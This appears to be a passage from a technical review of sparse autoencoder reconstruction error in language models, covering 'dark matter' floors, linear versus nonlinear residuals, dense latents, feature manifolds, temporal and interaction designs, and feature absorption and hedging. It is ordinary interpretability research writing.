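A wider SAE reconstructs noise only slightly better because, in a high-dimensional space, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent to reconstruct a random vector in 768 dimensions. With 32,768 random dictionary directions, the best one accounts for about 2% of the vector's squared length. With 16.8 million directions, a dictionary 512 times as large, the best one accounts for about 4%.

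The error on noise still falls, though. At an exponent of −0.04, making the dictionary 128 times as wide lowers the error by 18%, while at −0.26 it lowers the error by 72%. Over a limited range of widths, the sum of two such power laws looks much like a single power law plus a constant, so a good fit does not show that the error ever stops falling. The experiment shows that noise could produce the apparent floor, but it does not detect any noise in GPT-4.

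Incomplete training could also contribute. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE 128 times as wide needs about 23 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. Undertrained wide SAEs have more error than they would at convergence, which flattens the curve of error against width and raises any constant fitted to it.

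Superposition theory does not give the constant either. When $d$ features share $m$ dimensions, their total squared overlap must be at least $d(d-m)/m$, but Shi and colleagues point out that this bound applies to linear readouts of the features. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, and its residual measures error in the activation rather than in the feature values.

### Predicting the residual from the activation

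Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the reconstruction error. If an SAE has no direction for a feature $c$, and $c$ is at right angles to everything else in the activation, then projecting the activation onto $c$ recovers exactly what the SAE missed. A linear map of the activation should therefore predict the error caused by missing features, at least when those features do not overlap much with the ones the SAE has learned.

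Engels and colleagues used the original Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped about the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. They fitted each linear map on 150,000 of the remaining activations and tested it on another 97,000.

The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0, as one would expect if such SAEs miss fewer features.

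These percentages are averages over the coordinates of the residual, and Shi and colleagues warn that such an average is not the same as the share of the total error that the map predicts. Suppose the map predicts 20% of the error variance in one coordinate, where the variance is 9, and 90% in another, where it is 1. The average is 55%, but the map predicts only 27% of the total. The same caution applies to the claim in Engels and colleagues' abstract that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable.

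Predicting only the squared length of the residual worked better, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance. This too could result from missing features. If the residual is a sum of orthogonal features, each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active ones. A projection onto $\sum_i s_i y_i$, where $y_i$ are the feature directions, gives this sum exactly. When the strengths vary, the prediction is no longer exact but can still be good. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the paper's formula gives a correlation of 0.90, although the paper prints 0.73, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

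Tokens that a small SAE reconstructs poorly tend to be ones that a large SAE reconstructs poorly too. This may be because some tokens are unusually complicated and need more active latents than either SAE allows, in which case widening the dictionary helps little. It may also be because some activations contain more noise.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The part of the residual that the linear map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues measured the second part as a share of the activation's variance:

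$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x} - Bx\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $B$ is the best linear map, with its constant term left out for brevity. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0. It fell as L0 rose. At the four other layers in the appendix, it also fell somewhat with width, although there were too few SAEs at those layers for a firm conclusion.

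For layer 20, Shi and colleagues list the fitted curve for the total error as

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This gives an error of 0.31 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.22 for one of 1,048,576. In the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, at roughly 0.155 each. If the nonlinear error stays at that level as the dictionary grows, the linear error falls to about 0.06 at a million latents and approaches 0.03 with further growth. Engels and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to features absent from the narrower dictionary. On these rough figures, absent features cause about 40% of the smaller SAE's total error, and about half of the total is nonlinear error that a wider dictionary would not remove.

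That breakdown depends heavily on the extrapolation. A power law with no floor can match the fitted curve at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents. At 131,072 latents, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the power law gives an error of 0.26 and the fitted curve gives 0.25. The two curves differ there by only one percentage point, although the fitted curve has a permanent floor of 0.186 and the power law has none. The horizontal line for the nonlinear error is also an extrapolation, and the decline at other layers is a reason to doubt that this error stays constant indefinitely.

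### Whether the two parts differ

If the linear error consists largely of missing features and the nonlinear error does not, a new SAE should learn more from the linear error. Engels and colleagues tested this on one SAE, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60, by training a new SAE on each part of its error for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. In an automated test, Llama 3.1 70B described latents and then predicted where they would fire. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher than those from the nonlinear error.

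These differences have the expected sign but are small. An SAE could explain 41% of the nonlinear error and 46% of the linear error. Some of that 41% may come from the original SAE's mistakes. A latent that often takes the wrong value leaves error along its decoder direction, and a second SAE can learn that direction.

The nonlinear error's squared length was also harder to predict from the activation than the linear error's. This result covers 329 SAEs, so it is much less likely to depend on one training run. Engels and colleagues take it as evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

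Both the linear and the nonlinear error affect the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, with perhaps a slightly larger improvement for the linear error.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the residual from SAE reconstructions at other points in the model. Reconstructions from SAEs on the preceding layer and on layer 19's attention and MLP outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but they caution that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction.

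### What nonlinear error measures

A short calculation shows how close that connection is. The residual is $x - \hat{x}$, and a linear map of $x$ can always reproduce $x$ itself. The only thing it can fail to reproduce is $\hat{x}$. If $\hat{x}_{\text{lin}}$ is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction from the activation, then

$$\text{nonlinear error} = \hat{x}_{\text{lin}} - \hat{x}$$

The nonlinear error is therefore the negative of the part of the reconstruction that is not a linear function of the activation. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would have no nonlinear error, so a low nonlinear FVU does not show that an SAE is good. Calling the error "nonlinear" also does not mean that the language model stores the missing information in a nonlinear form.

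Limits on L0 can produce nonlinear error. Suppose a feature has a value of 0, 0.4 or 3, each on a third of inputs, and its latent turns on only when the value is above 0.71. The SAE is then off by 0.4 when the value is 0.4 and has no error otherwise. A linear map of the feature's value can predict only 15% of the variance of this error, so the other 85% is nonlinear. Lowering the threshold below 0.4 would remove all of the error but raise L0. This may be one reason the nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises.

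Missing features can also produce nonlinear error if they overlap with the learned ones. Suppose an SAE reconstructs every feature in its dictionary perfectly, and the missing features account for a fraction $f$ of the variance. If the two groups are uncorrelated with each other and each is spread evenly over all the dimensions, the best linear prediction of the missing part is $f$ times the centred activation. The linear error is then $f^2$ of the variance, and the nonlinear error is $f(1-f)$. For $f = 0.31$, less than a third of the residual is linear, even though missing features cause the entire residual.

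In one check, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and removed some of the directions to imitate an incomplete SAE. If a linear map could recover missing features, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have explained all the variance. Instead, the explained variance followed a parabola, with its lowest point when they had removed an intermediate share of the directions. The expression $f(1-f)$ also gives a parabola.

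Engels and colleagues think random directions imitate a language model's features poorly, and they got much better results from a more realistic test. They used an SAE's reconstructions in place of activations, so they knew every direction and latent value. They masked latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to the input to imitate dense structure and to the output to imitate errors that the SAE introduces. The input noise had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of dense structure, and the output noise had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of introduced error.

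The second check is good evidence that the method can work when features resemble an SAE's decoder directions. But those directions come from training with a linear encoder, which tends to avoid heavily overlapping directions, so the features that real SAEs miss may be harder to separate. The output noise was also random and so could not be predicted from the input, while an SAE's real mistakes may be predictable.

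The real residuals fall between the two checks. At 16,384 latents, about half of the residual was linear, more than the 31% that evenly spread features would give at that FVU. With evenly spread features, the nonlinear FVU would fall from 0.21 to 0.17 as the total fell from 0.31 to 0.22. That decline is slower than the total's, but it is not flat, so this simple model does not explain the trend in the middle layers. It does show that nonlinear error can exist without any mistakes in the latents the SAE has learned.

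### Other causes of linear error

Linear predictability alone does not identify missing latents. Three causes with different remedies all leave error that a linear map can predict:

- The dictionary lacks directions for some features, and a wider one would include them.
- Training biases the reconstruction, as when it makes every reconstruction 10% too small and leaves a residual of $0.1x$.
- Some dimensions hold dense structure that the SAE ignores at every practical width.

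Uniform shrinkage is probably not a large part of the linear error in Gemma Scope. The SAEs' reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but the norm identity gives the same shortfall for an unbiased SAE that misses 19% of the squared length. *Resurrecting the Salmon* also found a relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ close to 1 for these SAEs.

Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage in another way. If their linear map only reversed shrinkage, its prediction would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5. For an unbiased SAE that misses 19% of the squared length, the cosine should be about 0.44 if all the error is linear and about 0.62 if half of it is, so the measured value is no reason to suspect much shrinkage.

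Other training problems, such as dead latents and interference between overlapping directions, are harder to rule out because they can also leave error that a linear map can predict.

Linear error declines as width grows, which is the best evidence that missing latents cause much of it. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by copying latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding all the latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary lowered its mean squared error by about 10%. Any linear error that remained at very large widths would suggest dense structure instead. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs, alongside the sparse code, to capture that structure.

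### Training on a narrower kind of text

A dictionary of a fixed size can also cover more of the features in one kind of text if it does not have to cover other kinds. *Resurrecting the Salmon* tested this with JumpReLU SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at all values of L0 than Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind had trained on general text, and recovered more of the language model's loss.

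If a general SAE explained, say, 70% of the variance on medical text, a relative increase of 15% would raise that to 80.5% and remove about a third of the error. Much of a general SAE's error on specialised text therefore seems to come from how it divides its latents among subjects.

This gain may not come from removing a training artifact, because the medical SAE has the same number of latents and reconstructs medical text better by covering other subjects less. It would presumably do worse on general text. Averaged over all kinds of text, the error from the missing directions would still be budget error.

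On Gemma 2 9B, the medical SAEs had less linearly predictable residuals and a higher nonlinear FVU than Gemma Scope. *Resurrecting the Salmon* concludes that the medical SAEs had learned most of the linear structure and left a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder. However, nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, so the higher value means that the medical SAEs' nonlinear error was larger in absolute terms, even though their total error was smaller.

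If so, nonlinear error depends on the SAE's training data even for the same model and layer, so it cannot be a fixed property of the language model's activations. An SAE with more relevant latents reconstructs more of the activation through a nonlinear encoder, which can turn some linear error into nonlinear error while lowering total error.

Several features of the experiment limit what these results can show. On Gemma 2 9B, the target L0 rose with the dictionary's width, so the trend across widths cannot be compared directly with the flat trend at a fixed L0. The training text consists largely of exam questions in a uniform format, which an SAE can learn easily. Training used 49 million tokens, nearly the whole dataset, so if the test activations came from the same dataset, the medical SAEs were probably trained on most of them.

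### Comparing estimates of dark matter

Researchers have published several figures for what they call dark matter, including the floor of 0.186. Shi and colleagues collected four sets of results, three of them from institutional reports on proprietary models. Two of the four concern transcoders, which use sparse latents to imitate what part of a network computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

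| Model and method | What remains unexplained | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs of three widths | Variance of middle-layer activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, SAEs | Variance of activations, extrapolated to infinite width | 18.6% |
| 18-layer model, transcoder spanning layers | Influence on the output through paths that include error terms | 39% |
| 18-layer model, one transcoder per layer | The same | 63% |
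| Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracing of computations | Prompts without a satisfying account | About three quarters |

The table's figure for Gemma 2 9B is an extrapolated share of variance, while the figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku rests on the researchers' own judgment of whether an explanation satisfied them. The fourfold difference therefore doesn't mean that researchers understand Gemma 2 9B four times as well.

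Even for a single system, the share of influence that passes through error terms depends on the measure. For the cross-layer transcoder, it was 39% when researchers followed whole paths from input to output, but only 20% by a score based on individual connections.

Using one transcoder per layer left 22% of the error score for individual connections, almost as little as using a transcoder that spanned layers. The gap was wider when whole paths were scored, with error shares of 63% for one transcoder per layer and 39% for the transcoder that spanned layers. Shorter paths may explain some of this discrepancy, since the average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3 when the transcoder spanned layers, giving each path fewer chances to pass through an error term.

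Estimates based on variance can also hide error outside a dominant direction. Engels and colleagues dropped the first tokens of each passage, which removes this problem in some models but not in others. Delisle and Tan found that excluding only the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

They also measured the error outside the dominant direction in their own TopK SAEs, which had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. With 64 active latents, these SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, depending on the model. The researchers did not divide this error into linear and nonlinear parts or extrapolate it to greater widths, so their results cannot confirm or refute a floor near 19%.

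## What in the activations could a sparse code fail to capture?

Activations may not be sums of a few fixed directions that an SAE can read from one token at a time. Some signals could be present on nearly every token, some features could need more than one dimension, and some could have different effects when they occur together. These mismatches can't be distinguished from curves of error against width alone, so researchers have looked for each kind of structure separately.

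### Signals present on nearly every token

Some information matters at every token, such as how long the sentence has run, which a model needs to track to predict a full stop. A sparse code can represent such a signal only by using an active latent for it on almost every token. In an SAE with an L0 of 60, a ten-dimensional dense signal would take up about ten of the 60 active latents. Dense signals too weak to justify an active latent would remain in the reconstruction error.

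Trained SAEs contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates these latents or they reflect structure in the activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original, and far fewer than an SAE trained after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

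If training produced dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have learned its own. The test doesn't show whether the model itself uses dense variables, because a latent that only adds up several sparse features would also disappear with that subspace. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures. Others have a recognisable function. Some track the position in a sentence, paragraph or text. At layer 25, about 20% promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and another 40% respond to directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. One pair in this second group closely tracks the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Across the whole model, more than half of the dense latents remain unexplained.

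Even a single dense direction can take up more places than it needs. Suppose the activation is $a\,v$ with $a$ positive, and $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. Delisle and Tan show that two latents can then reconstruct it exactly:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-), \qquad d_\pm = \cos\theta\;v \pm \sin\theta\;u$$

One latent for $v$ would be enough, but the error is zero for every choice of $u$ and $\theta$, and a TopK SAE has no penalty favouring the shorter code. This may partly explain why some of their SAEs used almost all their active latents on directions partly aligned with one dominant direction.

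The obvious remedy is to add a dense path beside the sparse code. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, does this for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The path maps the activation linearly down to $r$ numbers and back up, so it can reproduce an $r$-dimensional subspace without using any latents. For a fair comparison, those $r$ numbers should count against the sparsity budget. Delisle and Tan stored the dominant direction separately, which is equivalent to a dense path of rank one. When they counted it against the budget, nearly all of the gain on Qwen-2.5-7B remained, as did 68% to 80% of the much smaller gain on three other models. A different design can therefore absorb low-rank dense structure at the same budget, at least when one direction dominates.

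Google DeepMind trains its latest SAEs with a penalty on latents that fire often. Sun and colleagues object to such penalties because the signals these dense latents carry seem to be real. If they are right, the penalty pushes those signals into the residual or spreads them over latents that fire less often.

### Features on circles and other surfaces

A feature can also need more than one dimension. For instance, a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. No single direction represents such a feature, and the number of latents needed to represent it depends heavily on how many are allowed to be active at once.

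Suppose the activation is a point on a circle of radius 1, with every angle equally likely, and $n$ latents have decoder directions spaced evenly around it. With one active latent, the best code picks the nearest direction and projects the point onto it. If the angle between them is $\delta$, the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. Averaging over all points gives

$$\text{FVU} = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right) \approx \frac{3.3}{n^2}$$

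| Latents on the circle | Error with one active | Error with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 0 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 0 |

With one active latent, it takes 19 latents to bring the error below 1% and 58 to bring it below 0.1%. With two active latents, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each of the two axes. Three directions 120 degrees apart would also be enough, but an encoder with one linear map and a threshold can't compute the latents' values exactly.

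On a circle, the error with one active latent still falls quickly as latents are added, but on surfaces with more dimensions it falls much more slowly. On a sphere in eight dimensions, however one arranges 1,000 directions, some point will have an error of at least 23% with one active latent. A million directions still leave some point with an error of about 3% or more, and getting every point below 1% takes at least 68 million directions. With eight active latents, 16 directions reconstruct the whole sphere exactly. In 30 dimensions, doubling the number of latents lowers the one-latent error by only about 5%. Someone who widened the dictionary at a low L0 could easily mistake this slow decline for a permanent floor, although all of the error is budget error that a higher L0 would remove. The floor that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 falls as $k$ rises, which is consistent with this explanation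 but also with others.

Surfaces can also cause error elsewhere, by taking up latents needed for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents tiled it. The gain comes at least partly from a lower penalty. With four latents along the axes, the activations for a point add up to 1.27 on average, whereas a single latent close to the point has an activation of about 1.

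Their model of a whole SAE assumes that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. Training divides $N$ latents among the features so as to minimise the total loss. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as

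$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

because the common surfaces absorb most of the new latents. In one simulation, a single common surface left an SAE with 100 million latents representing only 3 million features.

Nobody knows either exponent for a real model. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They offer two guesses for $\alpha$. The first, based on scaling laws for language models, is 0.07 to 0.34. The second is based on the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents, which fall with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take these slopes to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, since by their definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative. Taken at face value, those slopes would put the SAEs in the harmless case.

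Another result also suggests that tiling is limited in practice. When the synthetic points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, which Michaud and colleagues consider the more realistic case, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, probably one for each direction of each axis. This is likely because a latent with a fixed threshold fires on a wider arc when the feature is strong and doesn't fire when it is weak, so it can't mark out one piece of the circle. TopK might still tile in this case because it compares latents with each other, but the experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU.

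They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, where it should produce decoder directions that almost coincide. Few latents had a neighbour that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, every such neighbour was dead. This search can detect only fine tiling, because neighbouring directions on a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 only when at least 26 latents share the circle. With eight latents, the cosine is 0.71.

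### Very rare features

A sparse sum can represent a rare feature, which is missing only because more common features took the available latents. In Michaud and colleagues' model, when all features are one-dimensional, an SAE learns them in order of frequency, and the error from the missing ones falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of latents. Reducing that error to a tenth takes 100 times as many latents if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and nearly 900 times as many if it is 0.34. This is budget error, so changing the activation function would not help.

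Training can make this worse. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears only about 800 times in a training run of 8 billion. A latent for this feature would have about a one-in-three chance of not firing in a given stretch of 10 million tokens. If that happened, Gao and colleagues' training method would treat the latent as dead and start retraining it on other errors.

### Interactions between features

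An SAE reconstructs an activation as a sum of contributions from its latents, so each latent makes the same contribution whichever others are active. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that activations also encode how features combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". An SAE could give such a combination its own latent, but 50,000 latents form about 1.25 billion pairs, too many for each to have one.

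Claflin's design adds two terms to the SAE's reconstruction, both computed from the latents $z$. One is linear. The other uses products of latents, with a short learned vector $v_i$ for each latent:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i v_i z_i\big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i z_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j\, z_i z_j$$

The products are taken entry by entry. Squaring the sum produces the product of every pair at once, so the network does not have to store a weight for each pair.

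On layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, adding these terms to a trained SAE lowered its error by 23.4%, and training everything together lowered the error by 41.3% relative to an ordinary SAE. The linear term accounted for 95.5% of the first gain. This undermines the case for interactions, because a linear function of the latents is a second decoder, and adding its matrix to the first gives an ordinary SAE. If both terms use the same latents, most of the gain must come from correcting a decoder that was suboptimal for its code. The products account for the rest, about 1% of the original error.

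The baselines are another reason for doubt. The joint model's error of 0.162 is well below the 0.275 of the SAE in that comparison, but above the 0.136 that Claflin reports for another ordinary SAE of the same width. The linear term alone removed 50.9% of the excess damage to the language model's predictions, and both terms together removed 51.9%. A better test would refit the ordinary decoder before adding the products.

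Interactions may still matter to the model. Forcing one of the nonlinear units to different values changed the scores of formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027), though Claflin had picked that unit for its sensitivity to the same distinctions. But so far there is little evidence that interactions make up much of the residual.

### Structure carried across tokens

A topic can last for hundreds of tokens, but an SAE has to encode it again at each one. The activation already contains whatever context the model has carried forward, so earlier tokens add no information about that context. They could still help an imperfect encoder by indicating which latents are likely to be active, or by restoring a latent that the sparsity limit had cut.

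*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* directly tests whether latents from the previous token can account for some of the reconstruction error. It multiplies each of these latents by a learned weight and adds the result to the current reconstruction. For BatchTopK SAEs, this removed 0.89% of the error on Pythia-160M and 0.40% on Gemma 2 2B. The effect is very small but real, since latents from unrelated text removed none of the error. The test could miss more complicated dependence on the past because it allows a latent to contribute only along its own direction.

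The design proposed in the paper gives each latent a memory. If $a_t$ is the latent's new value at token $t$, the decoder reads

$$h_t = \lambda\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t$$

where $\lambda$ is learned separately for each latent. Only about 22 new values are nonzero per token, but old values fade gradually, so the decoder reads hundreds of nonzero numbers. To make the comparison fair, Luo and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also limited every decoder to the 20 largest. The table gives the variance left unexplained.

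| Values the decoder reads | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 20 largest | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Persistent, 20 largest | 7.9% | 31.1% |
| BatchTopK, all (19 to 20 on average) | 6.9% | 27.1% |
| Persistent, all (476 and 560 on average) | 6.7% | 27.5% |

With 20 values each, the Persistent SAE has about 10% more error than BatchTopK. This comparison puts the Persistent SAE at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its decoder learned to use the full memory, but even with all its values its error is only about equal to BatchTopK's. Temporal Feature Analysis, a much larger design that uses attention to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens, left 38% of the variance unexplained on Gemma.

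Memory might help more in larger models. The median $\lambda$ rose from 0.125 on Pythia-160M to 0.338 on Pythia-12B, although a latent with $\lambda = 0.338$ still keeps only about a third of its state from one token to the next. The benefits the paper demonstrates come from latents that follow the subject of a text or retain signs of a malicious instruction.

### Variation spread over many directions

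A language model computes its activations from the text with no randomness apart from rounding, so "noise" in an activation can only mean variation that no small set of recurring directions captures. Shi and colleagues define the residual of their feature model as "unmodeled structure or noise", and the two are hard to separate in practice.

A sparse code can miss variation that is spread evenly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple model in which an activation is one stable direction plus Gaussian variation of this kind. Suppose the variation has a mean squared length of 1 and covers 1,000 orthogonal directions, so that it contributes about 0.03 along each. Even if the dictionary contains every direction and its reverse, a threshold of 0.1 leaves 98% of the variation unexplained. Capturing half of it takes about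 124 active latents. A dense path of rank 10 captures only 1%.

In that model, the spread-out part represents how one piece of reasoning differs from another, and sparsity suppresses it because it is spread out. The model is an illustration, however, and nobody has measured how much of a real residual has this form.

Engels and colleagues found that the residual matters to the language model's predictions. An Alignment Forum post, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, describes removing the SAE errors from Gemma 2 2B's circuit for subject-verb agreement. This destroyed the model's performance on the task, but restoring a small group of SAE latents in later layers brought it back completely. So whatever the errors contributed must have reached those later layers in a form that a sparse code could represent. The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate features spread over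 several layers, but an attempt to confirm this stalled.

### Sparse sums or current autoencoders?

Dense signals and surfaces could be a problem only for today's autoencoders. Michaud and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of a few active features, each of which may occupy a subspace of several dimensions, so their model is still sparse and linear. An autoencoder that selected whole subspaces and had a separate dense path would match this model. It would represent the circle with one active feature and two numbers, giving an L0 of one or two depending on which we count. For dense signals of low rank, the evidence suggests that the problem does lie with today's autoencoders, since these signals come from an identifiable subspace and a dense path can absorb at least the largest of them.

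Sparse codes may have a deeper limit, because each repair gives up part of what made them attractive. A dense path reconstructs a subspace without separating the signals inside it. Dense latents that are nearly always active together can also fail to separate the signals, because they can span the right subspace with the wrong axes and reconstruct it equally well. If interactions or widely spread variation were common, a short list of independent latents would no longer describe the activation, whatever the encoder. The measurements so far give little support for this, but the tests of interactions and memory were small and allowed only simple forms of each.

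Latents that reconstruct activations well pose the most direct challenge to the sparse picture. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B whose meaning seems to depend on the text. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model along such pairs and asked a second model which side each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the second model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The directions may have a general meaning that nobody has recognised. If they don't, a fixed description of each latent would be wrong even where the reconstruction is exact, and measuring the residual would not reveal the error.

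## Can an autoencoder reach a lower error by learning the wrong features?

An SAE can reach a lower error by learning the wrong features, sometimes even when its dictionary has room for all the true ones. Its training loss depends on how closely the latents add up to the activation and, in some designs, on how many latents are active or how large they are. The loss doesn't measure whether the latents match the true features, so training will distort a correct latent whenever that lowers the loss.

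### One latent for every combination

Gao and colleagues' limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent, has a small finite version. Suppose three orthogonal features are each active independently on half of the inputs, with strength 1. The true dictionary has three directions and needs 1.5 active latents on average. A dictionary with seven directions, one for each combination of active features, never needs more than one. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ and rows that match the decoder columns always selects the right combination and reconstructs the input with zero error. The true dictionary with $k = 1$ leaves 42% of the activations' squared length unexplained.

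The dictionary of combinations is on a better frontier but is much less useful. Its latents for "first and second" and "second and third" are separate labels that don't show that both cases contain the second feature. With 30 features, it would need over a billion latents. Comparing SAEs at equal width rules out dictionaries this large, but some distortions need no extra latents.

### Absorption

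Many features are special cases of others. Suppose a model represents "bird" by the direction $p$ and adds an orthogonal direction $c$ when the bird is an owl. An owl then has the activation $p + c$, and any other bird has $p$. Two different dictionaries of two latents can each reconstruct both activations exactly.

| Dictionary | Latents for a bird | Latents for an owl | L1 penalty for an owl, with $\lambda = 1$ |
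|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the owl latent includes the "bird" direction, and the bird latent doesn't activate on owls. Researchers call this absorption. It uses one fewer active latent on every owl, so both the L0 and L1 penalties are lower. Under TopK with $k = 1$, the absorbed dictionary has no error, while the dictionary with the true features has a squared error of 1 on every owl. A linear encoder can produce this absorption, since the row $p - c$ gives the bird latent a pre-activation of 1 on an ordinary bird and 0 on an owl.

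Anyone who uses the bird latent to detect birds will miss all the owls, even though the latent looks correct on every input where it fires.

### Hedging

Absorption lowers the number of active latents. Hedging lowers the reconstruction error of an SAE with too few latents by merging correlated features.

Suppose feature $a$ is on for half of the inputs. Feature $b$, at right angles to it, is on for 60% of the inputs with $a$ and 20% of those without. Both have strength 1, and the SAE has only one latent. If its decoder column is $a$, the best decoder bias for $b$ is its average, 0.4, and the mean squared error is 0.24. If the column is $a + 0.4b$ and the bias is $0.2b$, the reconstruction contains $0.6b$ when $a$ is on and $0.2b$ when it is off. The error falls to 0.20, but the latent no longer represents $a$ alone.

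The amount of $b$ in the column is the difference between the two percentages. It is zero if the features are independent and negative if $b$ is rarer when $a$ is on. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error itself, unlike the tilt that an L1 penalty causes, so removing the penalty does not prevent hedging.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with synthetic activations made from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. The features were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were active per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one per feature.

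With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature correctly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were especially distorted.

They then built an SAE by hand from the true feature directions and set its L0 to 5 as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so the wrong features gave 44% less error at the same width and L0. The trained SAEs reconstructed better than the true dictionary at L0 values below 11 generally, so a researcher who relied on a plot of the frontier would reject the correct dictionary.

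An SAE can reach a lower error by learning a wrong direction, as an example with two orthogonal features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, shows. Three cases are equally common: $f_1$ is on alone, $f_2$ is on alone, or both are on, always with strength 1. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. If its decoder columns match the true directions, it loses one feature whenever both are on, and the average squared error is 0.33. If the second column stays at $f_2$ but the first tilts about 32 degrees towards it, the reconstruction gets worse when $f_1$ is on alone but much better when both are on, and the average error falls to 0.13.

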